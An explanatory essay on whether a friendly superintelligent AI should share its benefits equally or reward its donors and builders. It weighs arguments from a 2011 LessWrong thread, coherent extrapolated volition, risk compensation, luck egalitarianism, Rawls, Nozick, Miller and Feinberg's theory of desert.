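# Should a friendly AI share its benefits equally or reward those who helped create it?

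## The question and the ideas it rests on

A friendly AI is a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for people. If anyone managed to build one, it would probably have far more to give away than any government or charity ever has, though not an unlimited amount. It could give everyone an equal share, or it could give more to the people who made it possible, such as the donors who paid for the work, the researchers who did it, or those who held back from building something more dangerous first.

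On 30 December 2011, a user named TwistingFingers asked this question on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, in a short post titled *Would a FAI reward us for helping create it?* ("FAI" means friendly AI). TwistingFingers wrote that resources will still be limited after a superintelligence arrives, because only so much computation can happen before the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. They added that nothing forces the AI to allocate that computation fairly, and that if it didn't, the people most likely to gain would be those who had helped create it. They asked how much extra one should expect for various kinds of contribution, and whether a donation to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) would be enough.

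The SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2011 it was still far from building a friendly AI. According to notes on its plans published by Open Philanthropy (2011), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was going to a conference that year, hoping to make the connections he would need to assemble a friendly AI team later. A donation in 2011 therefore slightly raised the chance that someone would eventually try to build one.

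LessWrong readers voted the post down to minus eleven, but they still argued about it. One of them answered the word "unfairly" with "No, fairly." TwistingFingers seems to have assumed that a fair division is an equal one, while the reader thought it would be fair to give more to the people who helped. Most of the disagreement about the question is over which of these divisions is fair.

### Superintelligence, the singularity and friendliness

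A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In a conversation with Holden Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn imagined systems as far above us in intelligence as we are above insects. He found it hard to believe that such systems would not change the world completely.

The singularity is the period in which such a system arrives and transforms the economy and society. It might happen through self-improvement, an idea that Riley Harris explains in a summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts it. Harris describes people building an AI that can improve itself. Each round of improvement makes it better at improving itself further, and many rounds might leave it much smarter than the average human. The question about reward doesn't depend on this idea, because a slow arrival would raise the same problem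 if a superintelligence ended up controlling most of what there was to divide.

"Friendly" needs a more careful definition, because people were already stretching the term when TwistingFingers asked the question. Luke Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World*, posted two days after the question, cites a 2001 work by Yudkowsky for the term. Earlier that December, another LessWrong user, snarles (2011), defined a friendly AI in *Selfish reasons for FAI* as one that understands human values, and was content for those to be a single person's values. A commenter, timtyler, objected that one person's preferences may include harming other people, and that calling an AI friendly for serving such preferences goes against what the word was meant to convey. Someone else suggested "Genie AI" as a separate name for an AI that serves one person.

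An AI that merely obeys one owner gives everyone else whatever that owner wants them to have, which leaves little to argue about in dividing resources. The choice between equal shares and reward becomes a real question only if "friendly" is used in the stricter sense, which excludes such an AI.

Even the stricter sense doesn't settle the answer. One reader of TwistingFingers's post pointed out that some behaviour, such as torturing people, would show at once that an AI was not friendly. Giving extra to its helpers would not show that, and neither would declining to. (Readers fell out over whether the programmers' wishes could then decide the matter.)

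### What people would want if they knew more

People disagree about what is good for them and are often wrong about it, so "good for people" has to be defined. LessWrong's users had in mind Yudkowsky's (2004) attempt to do this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, seven years earlier.

Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but disappoint him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. By "extrapolating" he means working out a volition, which people do for each other every day. A guest who asks for milk in her coffee does not want sour milk, and a host who notices that the milk has gone sour will open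 a fresh carton without discussing it.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal that a friendly AI act for humankind as a whole by doing what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, had thought longer, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

Some of those conditions correct for more than missing facts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts others, but this is a rationalisation, and his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. The same procedure can be applied to a donor who says that justice requires extra resources for people who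 donated. CEV would have to determine whether she would still say so if she were more the person she wished to be, or whether she says it because she donated. The answer may differ from donor to donor.

The word "coherent" also affects how benefits would be divided. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider how strong and clear people's preferences are rather than take a majority vote, so a mild, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement to steer people into a specific future than to rule one out. Giving contributors a larger share seems to be a specific future in this sense, so a determined minority could perhaps block it. Equal shares are a specific future too, so it isn't obvious that they would do any better.

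CEV is therefore a way of looking for an answer, which its definition doesn't supply. DanArmak, another commenter on snarles's post, complained that there are many ways to combine individual values, that people will disagree about which to use, and that no one had proved that proposals like CEV have a solution, let alone a unique one. Yudkowsky thought that arguing over the content of friendliness was easy, fun and a distraction from the technical work, and likened it to planning the victory party before winning the revolution.

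### What a reward is for

Suppose a family loses its dog and a stranger brings it home. The family might give the stranger £100 out of gratitude, though nobody had mentioned money. They might pay because they had promised the stranger the day before that they would. Or they might pay because they had put up notices offering a £100 reward to get people looking. A friendly AI could have one of these reasons to reward the people who helped create it without having the others.

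Gratitude is a response to what a helper has already done. Philosophers use "desert" for what others owe the helper on that ground, whether or not giving it does any further good. One of the replies to *Would a FAI reward us for helping create it?* appealed to this. Imagine, the reader wrote, that a group of people had saved you and your species from near-certain death and given you and those dear to you an unbounded and wonderful life. Would you reward them? If most people would, then a friendly AI plausibly might as well. The appeal seems fair, but people who thank their rescuers usually give something of their own, while the AI would be giving from a supply on which everyone else also has some claim. The example also leaves the size of the reward open, since even a statue would count as one.

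A promise, by contrast, binds only if someone made it, and it covers only the people and terms it named. A donor who met those terms could insist on payment even if her money achieved nothing, while someone who did enormous good without hearing of the offer could not. TwistingFingers's hypothetical donor was promised nothing. Her guess about how a future AI will behave gives her a reason to hope, but no grounds for complaint if she is wrong.

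The third reason is to give people an incentive, as the family's notices on the lamp posts do. An incentive works by changing what people expect, and so what they do. Once the dog is home, paying the £100 can't cause anyone to find it. A reader made this point against TwistingFingers, arguing that you have already predicted what the AI will do and decided whether to contribute, and that whether the AI rewards you afterwards can't change either. The family may still want to pay so that people trust its notices if the dog gets lost again, but a friendly AI needs to be created only once.

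### Equal shares of what?

"The same for everyone" is ambiguous too. The AI could equalise resources, giving each person the same quantity of energy, matter or computation. It could equalise welfare, so that each person's life goes equally well. Or it could equalise influence, giving everyone an equal say in what happens to the world.

Equal resources don't produce equal welfare when people have different needs. Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 units of energy to divide between them. Ann needs one unit for each year of good life, while Ben needs four because he has a condition that takes a lot of energy to treat.

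| Rule | Units for Ann | Units for Ben | Ann's good years | Ben's good years | Total good years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Equal welfare | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Most good years in total | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who believes in equality has to choose between the first two rows, and both have drawbacks. If Ann and Ben get equal resources, Ben has a quarter as many good years as Ann, through no fault of his own. If they get equal welfare instead, Ann loses 30 good years and Ben gains seven and a half.

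The bottom row came up in the replies to TwistingFingers. One reader expected a friendly AI to maximise the total fun across the population over time, and so to ignore past contributions. It would give resources to whoever yields the most fun per unit, and the reader pictured easily pleased people on a drug, in suspended animation for as long as possible. Another reader protested that LessWrong would call such an AI a failed attempt at a friendly one, and offered to bet $100 that Yudkowsky would consider the prediction a complete misreading of Fun Theory, his account of what makes a life worth living. The arithmetic in the bottom row is sound, even though the scenario is a caricature. The rule behind it gives no weight to past help or to equality, so Ben would still get nothing if he had built the AI himself.

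A person can use a share of resources for consumption, meaning a good life for oneself, or for influence, meaning a say in what the wider future is like. Ann might spend her share on a house and a very long retirement. Ben might spend his on making sure that a distant galaxy stays empty, or fills up with people who share his religion. Past a certain point, Ann's comfort need not take anything away from Ben's. Influence is closer to zero-sum, because if Ben's weight in a joint decision rises from a half to two thirds, Ann's has to fall to a third. Someone could therefore reasonably be happy for the AI's designers to have bigger houses but object strongly to their having more say over the future.

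### Why the limit matters

One reader who replied to TwistingFingers considered the question moot, because they expected a friendly AI to give "a baby universe to everyone who wants one". Another wasn't sure what to expect but certainly wanted the AI to do that.

If the AI could make new universes on request, the reply would be a good one, at least for consumption. Supporters of equal shares could not say that giving a helper ten universes made anyone else worse off. Their remaining worry would be about influence over the universe everybody already lives in, since owning a private one gives no extra say over it.

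If the supply is fixed, any reward for helpers comes out of other people's shares. Suppose there are 100 units and ten people, two of whom helped to create the AI. Equal shares are 10 units each. If the AI first sets aside 20 units for the two helpers and then divides the other 80 equally, each helper ends up with 18 and everyone else with 8. The eight people who did not help have each lost a fifth of their equal share. How hard it is to justify that loss to them depends on whether 8 units is a life of plenty or barely enough, which in turn depends on how much a friendly AI would have to divide.

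### Four ways to divide

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, has set out four ways humanity might divide its resources after a singularity that goes well. He mentions in *evhub's shortform* that he works at the AI company Anthropic and speaks only for himself. He grants that people with a superintelligence on their side could ask it what to do, but he thinks the options are worth discussing in advance because what people expect to happen after the singularity affects how they behave now.

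1. Each person receives resources in proportion to what he or she already controls, including AI systems.
2. Every person now alive receives the same amount.
3. The AI keeps control of everything and uses it wherever it does the most good, with no special preference for people who already exist.
4. Each person receives resources in proportion to the social value that his or her past actions turned out to have.

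Option 2 is equal shares. Option 4 is retroactive reward, which people can support because they think helpers deserve more or because they expect the prospect of payment to produce more help. The other two options reject both equal shares and reward. The AI could also mix approaches, for example by first guaranteeing everyone a minimum amount, or floor, and then dividing the rest according to contribution.

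## The case for equal shares

Anyone who favours equal shares has to explain why what people did before the AI existed should not affect what they get afterwards. Equal shares would give the same amount to a donor who gave most of her savings to the project, a researcher who turned down a better-paid career to work on it, and a farmer in Peru who had never heard of it. People have argued for equal shares, or something close to them, on several grounds, but some of the better arguments support a weaker conclusion than equality.

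### No special standing for the builders

In 2004 Yudkowsky, who hoped to build the AI himself, wrote that friendly AI programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve, a priori, a larger vote than anyone else. Someone has to program the first superintelligence, but he took it for granted that doing so would give them no special moral privileges. Having control of the AI does not entitle its programmers to use it for their own ends.

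He was happy to give the builders credit. When a questioner objected that the AI would be an outsider fixing problems that humanity ought to fix for itself, he answered that the Singularity Institute's team and donors were human too, and that she was welcome to hold them morally responsible for the fix. So in his view a donor might help save everyone alive and still have only one vote. He did sell donors one privilege, the right to speculate about what CEV would decide. Members of the SL4 mailing list had to give the institute $10 to do so for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the singularity.

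To show why nobody should get special treatment, Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world. You may advise the AI's builder on whether to listen to Dennis, but the builder will delete your name from the advice before reading it. "Give the world to me" then becomes "Give the world to ___", and Dennis can fill in the blank as easily as you can. Even if you are completely selfish, your best general advice is that the builder should ignore everyone who makes such demands.

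A proposal can seem to pass this test because it contains no names, yet still describe the person it favors. "Give the world to whoever wrote the first line of the code" fits exactly one person, who may be the adviser. "Reward contributors" has a milder form of the same problem when a donor recommends extra resources for donors.

In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, al-Qaeda programmers are skilled and cautious enough to build a friendly AI. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never do it. They need advice that he could accept and that they would be willing to follow themselves, so they tell him to take the wishes of the whole world into account.

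A donor who wants extra for the funders of a friendly AI can test her rule the same way. She has to want it even if the AI's funders turn out to be al-Qaeda's. Many donors would balk at that, which suggests that they favour reward for their own side only. But if al-Qaeda really had produced an AI that was good for everyone, a consistent believer in reward would say that its backers had earned their extra, however strange that felt. The test may show that some supporters of reward are inconsistent, but it doesn't refute the principle.

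Someone also asked Yudkowsky whether a rare individual or group might have a better vision for the AI to follow than humanity as a whole. He strongly disliked weighting people's wishes by how wise and kind they are, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". Programmers who wrote in their own criteria of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. And if even the best people weren't good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate their wishes further, so it might as well extrapolate everyone's. Rewarding contribution could raise a similar problem, because programmers who defined contribution would probably give programming a lot of weight.

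All this concerns votes, though, which are a kind of influence. Someone could agree with all of it and still give donors a larger share of the benefits. Equal votes don't guarantee equal shares either, since people might vote for unequal ones. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to shut out the other 20%. His phrase "a priori" also allows the reply that people can earn special standing by helping, even if nobody starts with it.

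### Sharing the danger

Building a superintelligence might also kill people who had no part in the decision. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If the project could end in human extinction, its builders are risking her life along with their own, without asking her. They argue that fairness therefore requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

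We can normally compensate people after they are harmed. If a factory leaks and poisons its neighbours, for example, a court can make the owner pay them. If an AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay or be paid, so people can be compensated for that risk only if the harm does not happen. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the probability of harm that other people's activities impose on them, especially where full payment after the harm would be impossible.

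This gives everyone a claim to something, but the claims are equal only if the risks are. Everyone would run the same risk of dying, since extinction kills all of us, but some people would lose more years than others. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A twenty-year-old with 60 years left would lose six years on average, while an eighty-five-year-old with five years left would lose six months. Someone with a month to live risks almost nothing, and the AI might save him. If compensation is proportional to expected loss, the twenty-year-old should get twelve times as much as the eighty-five-year-old.

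She may also need little compensation for the risk. A 90% chance of gaining about seven years makes up for a 10% chance of losing 60, and a friendly AI might give her thousands of years. By this measure, the AI could compensate her many times over and still give its designers far more.

An egalitarian could answer that this compensates the girl for the danger but ignores her lack of consent. Had the builders needed her permission, she could have demanded more than compensation for the risk, and if they had needed everyone's permission, perhaps nobody would have accepted less than an equal share. This is probably the best argument from risk to equal shares. However, it depends on giving all eight billion people a veto over the project, which would then never have started.

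The principle also treats contributors differently. A company that raced ahead carelessly owes the girl something because it put her in danger, but a donor who paid for safety research made her safer and, on this ground, owes her nothing. Bostrom and colleagues warn in a footnote that charging people for the risks they create, without also crediting them for the good they do, could give worse incentives than ignoring both. Risk is therefore a good reason to deny rewards to reckless builders, but not to careful ones.

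The paper's standard of "universal benefit" requires only that everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else the transition could harm, get some share, not an equal one. Another of its standards is a reasonable degree of continuity, which includes not changing today's ranking of wealth more than necessary. Equal shares of a vast new supply of wealth would more or less erase that ranking.

### What the builders inherited

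In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented the obstetric forceps. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, while women and babies it might have saved went on dying. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts the family with Volvo, which let other carmakers use the three-point seat belt royalty-free after its engineer Nils Bohlin designed it in 1959.

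The Central Claim, as its defenders call it, is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no direct part in developing it. "Materially" means that people must receive goods or services they can actually use, not just an opportunity to benefit. The claim covers AI if AI proves as transformative as electricity was.

One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments starts from what they call the global tree of knowledge, the stock of ideas, data and methods that people have built up over millennia. AI, for example, rests on binary logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out long before anyone could build a computer. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see science as a common enterprise whose members accept that those who take from the stock should also add to it. AI developers take an enormous amount, so they owe a lot in return.

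The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively benefit from a public good don't normally have to pay for it, even if someone later bills them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers aren't passive, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. This seems right, but it leaves open whom they should repay, since contributors such as Leibniz and Boole are dead. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest reinvesting in the education, health and well-being of the people who will carry on the enterprise, which would spread the money widely but not equally.

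An egalitarian could argue more simply that no living person wrote Boole's logic, so no living person has a better claim than any other to what it yields. In the earlier example, there are 100 units and ten people, two of whom helped create the AI. Suppose, unrealistically, that someone could show that 90 of the units came from inherited knowledge and ten from the helpers' own work. Everyone would get nine units from the inheritance, and the helpers would split the other ten, ending up with 14 each. On this view, most of the supply is shared equally, but the helpers still get more than the others.

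Many living people have also helped to make AI possible. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention miners of rare earth minerals, teachers, transport workers and everyone whose taxes have paid for public research. They doubt that wages and prices have repaid these people fairly. It is harder to show that fishers, small children and the inhabitants of remote islands have contributed, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer two replies. The first is that humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common, as Thomas Paine thought it owned uncultivated land, so the islanders should get a return on the metals in the machines. The second is that nobody can trace contributions in enough detail to leave the right people out, so the best practical policy is to make sure that everyone benefits.

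The argument about living contributors is an argument for rewarding those who helped, applied to a much longer list of people. If the miner should be paid because she helped, so should the engineer, who probably helped more. The argument supports equal shares only as a fallback, when nobody can tell the contributions apart. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this when they allow that major contributions may deserve larger returns.

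### Need and the luck of birth

Human rights don't depend on having contributed anything. Article 27 of the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a narrow conception of rights, centred on basic needs such as food, health, shelter and education. They argue that people whose basic needs are unmet have a claim to a technology if it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet those needs.

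Critics can ask who has to provide it, since human rights traditionally bind states, not inventors. The paper answers that when states fail, the duty passes to whoever is best able to help. If a friendly AI controls most of the available resources, it is best able to help.

The human rights argument for equal shares is limited, because once everyone has what their rights require, it gives nobody a reason to ask for more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this, though they add that the minimum rises as technology improves, because people can reasonably expect better health and schooling in a richer age. Even with a rising minimum, if Ann and Ben are both above it, their human rights are no objection to Ann having ten times as much as Ben. Article 27 also protects the material interests of authors and inventors, so supporters of reward can cite it too.

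One argument for equal shares is that people don't choose where they are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. If they are right, whoever controls a huge new supply of resources has a reason to use it to narrow those gaps. Some philosophers agree that the gaps are unfair but deny that anyone who didn't cause them has a duty to close them. That objection matters less for a friendly AI than for a government collecting taxes, because the AI cares about people and may help them even without a duty to do so.

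But luck egalitarians object only to inequality that nobody chose. Suppose two neighbours had the same salary in 2011 and read the same appeal for funds, and one donated while the other bought a boat. The difference between them comes from their own choices, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that people may be entitled to what they gain through voluntary effort and skill.

An egalitarian can reply that most people never had the neighbours' choice. The girl in Azerbaijan had no money to donate and no way of hearing about the appeal. The paper cites research on "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had grown up with the means to do so. It also notes how much discovery depends on luck, as when penicillin turned up in a stray Petri dish. This is a reason to make rewards much smaller than a successful inventor might expect, but not to eliminate them, because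 the man with the boat still has no complaint.

Correcting for bad luck can also require giving someone more than an equal share, such as extra energy for Ben because of his condition.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that everyone can have a claim to something significant while some people have a claim to more. They rule out only a right to exclusive benefit, and they don't claim to have shown that everyone should get the same. By their standard, the Chamberlens acted wrongly, but an inventor could charge a fee that ordinary hospitals could afford. It seems a friendly AI could also give everyone a comfortable life and its designers a galaxy each.

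### Insurance behind a veil

Bostrom and colleagues also argue for sharing widely on grounds of self-interest. Nobody is sure when or where superintelligence will arrive, or who will build it. Most people also benefit less from each extra unit of wealth than from the one before, because they spend the first units on food and medicine and later ones on things like a nicer kitchen. People in that position are better off insuring one another by agreeing in advance that whoever ends up with the gains will share some of them.

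The paper makes the same argument about power. Most of us would rather be certain of controlling one life, our own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though both options average one life.

The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their class, wealth or talents. To illustrate the veil's effect, suppose a person will be one of ten people dividing 100 units and is equally likely to be any of them. Suppose also that her satisfaction is the square root of the units she receives, a simple way to model each extra unit adding less satisfaction than the last.

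| Division of 100 units among ten people | Average satisfaction | Certain amount that is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 3.16 | 10 units |
| 18 to each of two helpers, 8 to each of the others | 3.11 | 9.68 units |
| 91 to one person, 1 to each of the others | 1.85 | 3.44 units |

Equal shares rank highest, as they would on any measure that counts each extra unit for less than the one before. Behind the veil, a person would give up nearly two thirds of her equal share to avoid the bottom row, but only about 3% to avoid the modest reward in the middle row. She would choose that reward if the prospect of it raised the supply from 100 units to 104 and everyone's portion grew in proportion.

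The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same resources. If you didn't know whether you would be Ann or Ben, and your satisfaction was the square root of your good years, the policy with the highest average satisfaction would give Ann 80 of their 100 units of energy, because she gets more good years from each unit. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a related worry in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018). One of the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of guidelines for developing AI, says that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Lin feared that this principle would encourage people to reason only about total benefits, which can justify doing terrible things to a few.

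People have to agree to equal shares early for the agreement to work as insurance. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told Conn that the point of the principle was to say, before anyone knows who will have the technology, that it is not a private good. A company that is well ahead has less reason to sign. A past donor has even less reason to insure against a rule that favours donors, because she knows she is one. Rawls could ask her to imagine that she didn't know, but she might fairly ask why she should ignore her contribution when the dispute is about whether contributions should count.

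### The tyranny of the present

Hubinger defines equal shares as an equal division among everyone now alive, and he thinks the result would be a moral catastrophe. Once the present population owned everything, anyone born later would get only what an owner chose to give. If eight billion people divided the supply and another 792 billion came after them, 1% of people would have started with everything and the other 99% with nothing. The first owners might also lock in the values they held at the time. Hubinger calls this a tyranny of the present, with current people as the oligarchs. He adds that anyone who expected equal shares would have an odd incentive to spread their ideals and create as many like-minded people as possible before the division.

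One reader replied that the tyranny of the present "makes perfect sense", because it is rational for people alive now to use their resources to get what they want. Utilitarians who want to provide for future people can do so out of their own shares. If they use other people's shares, the reader argued, they are refusing to cooperate and giving everyone else a reason to do the same to them. The reader also thought that too little time remained before the singularity for creating supporters in advance to matter much.

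The reply to the reader was that if you chose from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whether you would live early or late, you wouldn't want the early people to have everything. The reader rejected this argument, saying that later people might differ from us in important ways, perhaps because someone had modified them, so that we could not meaningfully have been them. The reader added that if there were a sound argument for giving later people more, a superintelligent AI acting on the reader's behalf would understand it and act on it, so nobody needed to commit to anything now.

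This position is coherent, but it makes equal shares harder for an egalitarian to defend. If she refuses to go behind the veil of ignorance because she knows she is an early person, she can hardly ask a donor to go behind it when he knows he is a donor. She could still defend equal shares as a bargain among people who need each other's cooperation, but bargains tend to favour those with more to offer, such as the people who can build a superintelligence.

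The other arguments for equality have different implications for future people. Risk compensation favours the living, because the girl in Azerbaijan ran a risk that someone born in 2300 did not. The luck of birth is a reason to treat future people equally, since nobody chooses the year or the village they are born in. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the researcher Max Roser, who says that what largely determines our lives is "where and when we are born". Shared inheritance is also a reason to include future people, because someone born in 2300 would be as much an heir of Boole as we are.

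Yudkowsky's test also works poorly here. "Everyone now alive" contains no names, but every adviser who could recommend it belongs to the group. CEV is limited in a similar way. Arbital's later description, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, bases it on what "currently existing humans" would want, so people not yet born would count only as far as we turned out to care about them.

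An egalitarian who took Hubinger's objection seriously could have the AI hold back part of the supply and give each new person a share on arrival. This would shrink the shares of people already alive, perhaps by a great deal. The AI would also need to limit the copying of minds, since otherwise anyone could collect more shares by making more people.

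## The case that helpers deserve more

Most people would probably want to reward the rescuers imagined in the 2011 thread, who saved the whole species. Even though the danger is over and the rescuers may not have asked for anything, it seems right that people who did so much for everyone else should get something in return.

Before a friendly AI could act on this, someone would have to work out what the rescuers deserve and which part of what they did makes them deserve it.

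### The parts of a desert claim

Much of the modern discussion of desert goes back to the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's essay *Justice and Personal Desert* (1970). For Feinberg, saying that someone deserves a thing means that there is a kind of propriety in her having it, which must come from a characteristic she has or something she did. Philosophers now usually write the claim as "S deserves M in virtue of B", the formula in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. S is the person, M is the treatment she deserves, and B is the basis, the fact that makes her deserve it.

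"The donor deserves a galaxy in virtue of having given $1,000" has this form. You could agree that the donor deserves something for her $1,000 but find a galaxy absurd. You could also think that someone deserves a galaxy for designing the AI, but not for donating money.

What someone deserves usually has to suit the reason they deserve it. In Feinberg's examples, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student deserves a high grade for a good paper, an athlete deserves a prize for excelling in competition, and the victim of an industrial accident deserves compensation from a negligent employer. The example closest to an AI designer is a researcher who perfects a serum that prevents a disease. Feinberg thought she might deserve an expression of gratitude.

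The philosopher John Kleinig suggested in 1971 that a desert claim has a fourth part, the source from which the person deserves the treatment. A pupil who worked hard deserves praise from his teacher, not from a passing stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of someone who, after a long run of undeserved bad luck, deserves some good luck, though not from anybody in particular. The source still matters a lot for a friendly AI, because if the donor deserves something from the people she helped, the AI would be giving her what they owe her.

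Deserving a thing is different from being entitled to it. A son who never visited his father may be entitled to the whole estate because the will names him, while the neighbour who nursed the old man for ten years deserves some of it but is entitled to none. Donors to the Singularity Institute are in the neighbour's position because they had no contract that gave them part of the future. An investor with shares in an AI company may, like the son, be entitled to a part without deserving it.

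Gratitude is closer to desert, but only the people who benefited owe it. An athlete, by contrast, can deserve a prize from judges she has done nothing for. Gratitude also depends on why the helper helped. If an engineer worked on AI safety only because it paid well, the people she saved might feel less grateful to her than to a volunteer who contributed less.

A person's need doesn't depend on what they have done. Ben's condition takes a lot of energy to treat, which is a reason to give him more than Ann even if he has never helped anybody. A rich donor may deserve a lot without needing any of it.

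*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* develops the idea that it is good in itself for people to get what they deserve, because it is a fitting response to them. If so, a friendly AI would have a reason to reward helpers even if no one had expected it to and no one would ever hear about it.

Desert also doesn't settle what most people should get, because most people alive have done nothing, good or bad, that affects whether a friendly AI gets built. *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice* describes a related view, on which shares depend on what people are responsible for but equality is not the starting point. Someone who holds this view might be indifferent to how benefits are divided among people who have done nothing relevant. A supporter of reward therefore needs another principle for everyone who didn't help, and equal shares are an obvious candidate.

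### Paying people for what they contributed

Suppose two researchers each spend ten years on AI safety. One finds the method that makes the AI friendly, and the other's approach fails. They deserve the same reward if desert depends on effort, but the successful one deserves far more if it depends on contribution.

The political philosopher David Miller defends rewarding people for their contributions in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). In his view, people deserve rewards for performances that they intended and controlled. In an economy, the relevant performance is producing something other people value, and what they will pay for it roughly measures that value, provided monopolies and the like don't distort the price.

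Any such theory has to account for luck. Miller accepts that luck in a performance reduces desert, as when a novice archer shuts her eyes and hits the bull's-eye. He is less concerned about luck in circumstances, such as growing up near an archery club, because that kind of luck contributes to nearly everything people achieve. On this view, a donor who happened to come across the right website in 2011 could still deserve a reward for what she did next, but one who picked the charity that mattered by rolling a die would deserve less.

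But Miller limits desert to people who work together for some purpose, as in a firm. He thinks need is the right principle within a family or a close community, and equality among fellow citizens. The people who built the AI were in something like a firm, so his theory supports dividing the project's pay and credit by contribution. The other eight billion people had no part in the project, and if they relate to the builders more as fellow citizens do, his theory favours giving them an equal share of what the AI hands out. Donors who cite him would have to show that humanity as a whole was engaged in a joint project, which is hard to do when most people had never heard of it.

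### Nobody earns their talents

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves the talents they were born with, or the family and society they grew up in. What people contribute depends heavily on both, and their willingness to work hard depends partly on a fortunate upbringing. Rawls concluded that people can't claim to deserve a larger share of wealth merely because they contributed more.

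This fits the helpers of a friendly AI rather well. A researcher needs unusual mathematical ability and years of schooling. A donor in 2011 needed spare money, good English, an internet connection and enough free time to read long posts about the risk of human extinction.

Rawls allowed for unequal earnings. He thought that when a just society promises to pay for certain work, the people who do it are entitled to the pay. He compared this to a match whose winners are entitled to the championship even if spectators say the losing side deserved to win. The donors can't claim this kind of entitlement, since no institution had offered them anything.

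Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that someone can deserve a thing without also deserving everything that enabled her to earn it. If she had to deserve all of that too, nobody could deserve anything, because every achievement depends on having been born, and nobody deserves that. Nozick also complained that Rawls attributed everything noteworthy about a person to outside causes, even though Rawls wanted to protect people's dignity and freedom.

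Rawls's argument also seems to undermine blame. The executives of a company that raced ahead carelessly didn't choose their upbringing any more than the donor chose hers. Rawls thought that punishment and the distribution of wealth were too different for desert to work the same way in both. He may be right, but anyone who says that reckless builders deserve blame and careful ones deserve nothing has to explain why desert applies only to the reckless.

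A narrower version of the argument survives Nozick's reply. It grants that people can deserve things for what they do with undeserved talents, and objects only to the part of the difference between two people that comes from luck. The philosopher George Sher answered this version in *Effort, Ability, and Personal Desert* (1979). He argued that to show a difference in effort is undeserved, one must show that the person who did less could not have done more. Often that person could have done more, as the neighbour who bought a boat in 2011 could have.

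Sher's answer doesn't cover the girl in Azerbaijan, though, and a reward for the donor would reduce her share as well as the neighbour's. In principle the AI could leave her share alone and take the reward only from people who could have helped and didn't. But that would more or less fine the neighbour for buying a boat, and he could fairly object that no one had told him he had to donate.

### Thanks or resources

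Even if the rescuers deserve something, it may not be energy or matter. Feinberg thought that people basically deserve attitudes, such as gratitude or admiration, and that they deserve prizes and other treatment only as ways of expressing these attitudes. If so, helpers have no complaint when people express their gratitude without giving them extra energy or matter. Nils Bohlin's seat belt has protected an enormous number of drivers. Few of them have ever sent him money, but it would be strange to say that the rest have wronged him.

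Honouring helpers also uses very little of any limited resource. A friendly AI could keep an accurate record of who had done what, and people could decide for themselves how grateful to be. The AI could hardly be grateful on their behalf, and it shouldn't alter their minds to make them feel the proper amount of gratitude, since gratitude produced that way would not be theirs.

Still, thanks alone are sometimes not enough. If a stranger went broke helping a family make a million pounds, a thank-you card would be too little. Feinberg thought that people who do unpleasant or dangerous work deserve money as compensation, but only enough to bring them level with everyone else. Suppose a donor gave $50,000 in 2011, and everyone's eventual share is worth $10 million. Paying her back four times over would cost $200,000 and raise her share by 2%. On Feinberg's view, desert gives her a strong claim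 to something like that, but not to a vastly larger share.
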